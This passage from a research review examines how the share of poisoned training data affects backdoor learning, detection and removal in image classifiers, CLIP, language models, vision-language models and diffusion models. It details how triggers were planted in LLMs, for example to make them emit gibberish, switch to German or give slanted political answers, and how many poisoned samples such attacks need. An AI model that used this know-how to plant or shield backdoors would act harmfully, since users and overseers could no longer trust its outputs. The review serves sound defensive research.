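The exception was FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the model toward weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. The ASR after FT-SAM changed markedly at lower ratios. Dunnett and colleagues do not say in their text whether it rose or fell, but Min and colleagues' results for a simplified version of FT-SAM suggest that the defense works less well at lower ratios. As the ratio fell from 5% to 0.5%, the ASR after the simplified version rose from 2.99% to 43.04% for BadNets and from 1.96% to 61.93% for SIG, though it stayed below 3% for SSBA throughout.

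Dunnett and colleagues left out LC, one of the attacks with the sharpest drops, and pooled the other attacks, but neither choice would be enough to explain why their results differ from BackdoorBench's. In BackdoorBench's results for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the median ASR after fine-tuning fell from 91% at a poisoning ratio of 5% to 14% at 10%. Without LC, it fell from 89% to 17%.

Pooling results across datasets and architectures could hide more of the effect, because the sharp drops in BackdoorBench varied with the network. SIG is also the only clean-label attack in the larger study. It can poison every image in an average-sized target class only on CIFAR-10, so this can happen in just one of the study's 24 combinations of attack and dataset.

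The choice of defenses also matters. Dunnett and colleagues' main plot by poisoning ratio shows the eight defenses that did best overall. Of these, only NAD had the sharp rise and fall in BackdoorBench.

The number of clean images is another possible reason. On CIFAR-10, the defender had 20, 100 or 1,000 of them, compared with 2,500 in BackdoorBench. With fewer clean images, NAD and FT-SAM lost more clean accuracy and classified fewer triggered images correctly. A fine-tuning defense that lacks data may do poorly at every poisoning ratio. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Min and colleagues also used 1,000 clean images and saw a large effect.

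Dunnett and colleagues' results are compatible with sharp drops for particular attacks and networks, but they are strong evidence against a general rule that more poison makes backdoors easier to remove. A defender who doesn't know the attack or the poisoning ratio should give these results more weight than a curve for one network on one dataset.

They also found that Feature Shift Tuning did not beat plain fine-tuning overall. It left a slightly lower attack success rate, but it restored fewer triggered images to their correct classes. The near-perfect figures that Min and colleagues report may therefore not hold in other settings.

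### Detecting backdoored models

Some defenses, such as Neural Cleanse, must find a backdoor before they can remove it. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, give evidence that finding a backdoor is easier at higher poisoning ratios.

Yang and colleagues start from a detector called MMBD. For each class, MMBD searches for an input that makes the model's output for that class exceed its outputs for all others by the widest possible margin. A class with an unusually wide margin is probably a backdoor's target. But a class that is naturally easy to recognize can also have a wide margin and hide the real target. They therefore add a penalty that steers the search away from the class's ordinary features, which they estimate from ten clean images. In a simplified linear model, they show that excluding those features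 completely reduces the score of every clean class to zero, while the target class keeps a positive score because of the trigger.

They mostly used the lowest ratio at which each attack still worked well, then repeated four attacks on CIFAR-10 at 10%. This table gives the percentage of trials in which the detector both flagged the model and named the right target class:

| Attack | Lower ratio | MMBD, lower ratio | MMBD, 10% | With the penalty, lower ratio | With the penalty, 10% |
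|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5% | 90 | 98 | 88 | 96 |
| Input-aware | 5% | 76 | 88 | 84 | 96 |
| LC | 5% | 30 | 78 | 76 | 100 |
| Bpp (slightly reduced color depth) | 1% | 0 | 66 | 36 | 88 |

Every figure rose, but some only slightly. Each figure is based on 50 runs, five for each of ten models, so a gain of eight points amounts to only four runs. The biggest gain from raising the poisoning ratio from 5% to 10% was for LC, which again leaves no clean images in the target class at 10%. Bpp is clearer evidence because it changes labels, although its poisoning ratio rose tenfold.

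The effect of more poison depends on what the model learns from the added images. In another of their experiments, extra triggered images made a backdoor harder to detect. They used a version of BadNets that attacks images from only one class, and added triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. The model learns from these images to ignore the trigger except in the class under attack. As the total share of triggered images rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, detection with the penalty fell from 96% to 46%, while ASR fell only from 92.16% to 88.85%.

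### Poisoned data for CLIP

CLIP models learn from images and their captions instead of class labels. They place each image near its caption in a shared space, so they can classify a new image by finding the closest description. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor with an ASR of 100% by poisoning only 0.01% of the training data, or about 230 of 2.3 million image–caption pairs.

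Such a low ratio made the poisoned images easy to find. Huang and colleagues took random batches of 2,048 pairs and measured how far each image was from its 16th-nearest neighbor. At 0.01%, most batches contain no poisoned image, and any that appears usually has only clean neighbors, all far away. Ranking images by this distance put a poisoned image above a clean one 99.75% of the time. The poisoned images were thus separate from the clean ones at a ratio 100 times lower than the one at which Min and colleagues saw the two mix, so a low ratio does not produce mixed features in every kind of model.

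More poison weakened this signal. As the ratio rose, poisoned images had more poisoned images among their close neighbors, and their distances fell sharply while those of clean images barely changed. Huang and colleagues nevertheless report that detectors of this kind work at ratios up to 10%, which probably requires a different setting. At 10%, a batch contains about 205 poisoned images, so a poisoned image's 16th-nearest neighbor is likely to be poisoned too. The detector would need to use a neighbor beyond roughly the 205th to reach clean images. A defender could choose a high setting from the start, since results in Huang and colleagues' main tests were stable for settings from 16 to 256.

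Removing the poison also gets harder as the poisoning ratio rises. Huang and colleagues discarded the 10% of pairs that looked most unusual and retrained the model, which reduced the ASR of an attack that had poisoned 0.01% of the pairs from 100% to zero. If 10% of the pairs were poisoned, the same cut would remove them all only if every poisoned pair looked more unusual than every clean one.

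## Does the pattern hold for language and other generative models?

The evidence is mixed. In diffusion models, which generate images, triggers were easier to reconstruct at higher poisoning ratios. In a language model, one backdoor became harder to remove as the ratio rose, while a defense removed most of the others about equally well at every ratio.

More poisoned data could affect whether a model learns a backdoor, whether the backdoor survives later training on clean data, and whether a defense removes it. BackdoorBench's surprising result is about removal, while much of the work on language models is about whether the model learns the backdoor in the first place. For learning, the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share of the data.

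### Count and ratio

BackdoorBench cannot separate the two on CIFAR-10, where doubling the ratio also doubles the count.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100.

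The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 250 of them hold 420,000 tokens. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, the smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. As a share of all tokens, the poison was therefore

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model, and

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest.

The ratio fell more than twentyfold, but the attack worked about equally well.

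Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned existing models. In one test, they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the ASR passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The density of poisoned examples in each training batch matters as well as their total number. With denser poisoning, it took more poisoned examples to implant the backdoor, perhaps because the model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

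A lower ratio can mean more poisoned examples if the dataset is larger. BadNets failed with 50 poisoned images, or 0.1% of CIFAR-10, while Huang and colleagues' CLIP backdoor worked with about 230 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the training data. BackdoorBench's drops at 10% might likewise depend on the number of poisoned images, 5,000, rather than the ratio, although for clean-label attacks the share of the target class that is poisoned probably matters too.

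### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where adding clean data made a backdoor much stronger, which would not happen if only the number of poisoned examples mattered.

In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, a language model with instructions to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 100,000 extra lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting model gave 72.0% of its answers in German when a prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect.

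They also kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoning ratio. The share of German answers was zero with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison, and was zero again when every example was poisoned. A second set of runs gave 36.7% German answers with 30% poison and peaked with 35% poison, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

This curve resembles BackdoorBench's results under fine-tuning, but it shows how well the model learned the backdoor without any defense. BackdoorBench's undefended backdoors kept getting stronger up to 10%, its highest poisoning ratio. Clarke and colleagues saw the effect weaken only at much higher ratios.

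They also tested a small image classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7, plus ordinary images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. It then labeled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised that rate to 60.5%, while adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%.

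Even without the extra data, the classifier had learned a backdoor and almost always classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7. The clean images spread the backdoor to digits that had never carried the patch in training. BackdoorBench's label-changing attacks usually poison images from every class except the target, which leaves fewer classes for the backdoor to spread to.

### The regression account

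Clarke and colleagues explain their results with ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the model could link German to either. The task makes up much more of the prompt than the name does, so a small coefficient on the task is enough to fit the data, and the penalty favors small coefficients. The test questions mention Michael but don't involve number lists, so a model that has linked German to the task answers them in English. Clean lists show the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

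The model predicts that the following fraction of the trained behavior will appear on triggered prompts:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants *a* and *c* are the penalties on the task and the trigger, with *a* much smaller than *c*. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises *L* to 0.76. Clean data doesn't affect the term *c*/*n*ₚ, so having too few poisoned examples limits the backdoor regardless of the amount of clean data. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones.

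The formula gives the right general shape, but with perfectly matched clean data it puts the peak near 50% poison instead of 30% or 35%. It also can't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

BackdoorBench's clean-label attacks create a similar ambiguity at a 10% poisoning ratio, which leaves no clean airplane images, but those classifiers seem to have relied on the trigger instead. An easily learned trigger may stand out even without clean examples.

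In these experiments, Clarke and colleagues studied how models learn backdoors. They did not test whether a backdoor strengthened by clean data was also harder to remove.

### Survival through clean training

Souly and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive clean training in Pythia, an open language model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and added poisoned data that made the model switch from English to German. They tried three mixtures, which differed in how often poisoned batches appeared and how much poison each batch contained. Once the ASR was close to 100%, they trained on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps.

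The three backdoors faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so their order depended on when the researchers measured them. The experiment does not show that the poisoning ratio predicted the speed. With only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all the poisoned examples at the start. Training on 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the ASR close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. That is far more clean data than the 2,500 images BackdoorBench gives its defender, and that much training could hide differences that would show up after less.

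A more targeted repair needed much less data. Souly and colleagues trained their backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo models to answer German questions in English, and 100 examples reduced the ASR below 30%. However, a defender must first learn what the backdoor does to use this method, whereas BackdoorBench's fine-tuning needs no knowledge of the attack.

Neither result shows that realistic safety training would remove such backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. One of the studies they cite found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors.

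### Removing bias from a language model

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of removal in a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat to give slanted answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, with poison making up 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the fine-tuning data. Another language model scored each answer's negativity from 0 to 1. Before this fine-tuning, Llama-2-7b-chat scored 0.13.

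The two defenses tested were CROW and CleanGen. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal states change more smoothly from layer to layer, because triggers tend to cause abrupt changes. CleanGen leaves the model unchanged, but compares its output with a clean reference model's and replaces tokens to which the suspect model gives a much higher probability.

This table gives average negativity over the three topics, before and after CROW, for the backdoors that were meant to make answers negative:

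| Attack | 5% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI (slanted answers from GPT-4) | 0.40 → 0.33 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.41 | 0.39 → 0.46 |
| SFT (slanted answers from Llama itself) | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.42 → 0.11 |
| DPO (training to prefer slanted answers to normal ones) | 0.33 → 0.17 | 0.28 → 0.15 | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.34 → 0.19 |
| CBA (several trigger words together) | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.18 → 0.15 | 0.22 → 0.15 | 0.33 → 0.14 |
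| EmbedX (trigger words with altered internal representations) | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.22 → 0.19 |

VPI shows the opposite of BackdoorBench's pattern. CROW weakened the attack somewhat at a 5% poisoning ratio, but at higher ratios the model was more negative after the defense than before. Das and colleagues suggest that more poison embeds a backdoor more strongly, since it generally made the attacks more effective. That explanation doesn't fit VPI well, because VPI's scores before the defense hardly changed with the ratio.

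With SFT and CBA, more poison did make the backdoor stronger, but CROW still brought it down to about the original level. At 100% poison, CROW cut the SFT model's negativity from 0.42 to 0.11, but it also damaged the model. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, averaged 32% for the negative SFT models after CROW, compared with 46% for the original model and 25% for guessing.

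CleanGen worked at every ratio. Average negativity for VPI was about 0.14 at both 5% and 100%, and MMLU accuracy stayed close to the original level. The drawback is that the defender must run two language models at once, including a reference model without the backdoor.

The lowest ratio Das and colleagues tested, 5%, is BackdoorBench's second highest. They tested nothing between 5% and 33%, so they could have missed a drop around 10%. Their negativity score also differs from an ASR because an answer can be slightly or very negative. At 100%, there are no clean examples to teach the model when to behave normally. They scored negativity only on triggered prompts, so some of these models may have become more negative in general.

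### Vision-language models

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. It found that a trigger in the image draws the model's attention away from the text of the question. When the ratio of attention on the image to attention on the text is unusually high, the paper's defense, CleanSight, makes the model ignore the parts of the image that attract the most attention.

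They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000 examples at four ratios and measured how often a triggered image produced the attacker's phrase. This table gives the ASR (%) before and after CleanSight:

| Poisoning ratio | Poisoned examples | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 98.8 → 0 |
| 10% | 300 | 98.8 → 0 | 92.6 → 0 | 37.1 → 0.03 |
| 1% | 30 | 100 → 0 | 87.5 → 2.7 | 57.0 → 2.3 |
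| 0.1% | 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

ISSBA is the attack that BackdoorBench calls SSBA. CleanSight brought the ASR close to zero at every ratio where an attack worked. The ASR that remained at 1% fits BackdoorBench's finding, but it is too small to matter much. At 0.1% there was no backdoor to remove, which is unsurprising with only three poisoned examples.

The triggers also appear in BackdoorBench, but the defense is very different. CleanSight doesn't retrain the model, so the backdoor stays in the weights and could work again if someone used the model without the defense. The results therefore can't show whether fine-tuning would remove these backdoors more easily at 10% poisoning than at 1%.

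### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by gradually removing noise. In *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, Truong and Le (2025) studied attacks in which a trigger pattern added to the starting noise makes the model produce one particular image. They compared PureDiffusion, their own method for reconstructing an unknown trigger, with two earlier methods, Elijah and TERD. Elijah uses only the first denoising step to find traces of the trigger, while PureDiffusion uses many steps.

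Truong and Le varied the poisoning ratio from 10% to 50% in models trained on CIFAR-10. Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion all generally improved as the ratio rose. Near 10%, Elijah and TERD worked poorly, while PureDiffusion still worked fairly well. This resembles the results for Neural Cleanse in BackdoorBench.

However, some of the improvement may come from a stronger backdoor rather than better reconstruction. Truong and Le judged a reconstructed trigger partly by how often it produced the attacker's image, so a high ASR here means the defender did well. But they note that backdoors are generally stronger at higher ratios, so even a perfect copy of the trigger would probably score lower at 10% than at 50%. The test also used only one trigger and one target image, and it measured how well a defender could find the trigger, not whether the defender could then remove the backdoor.
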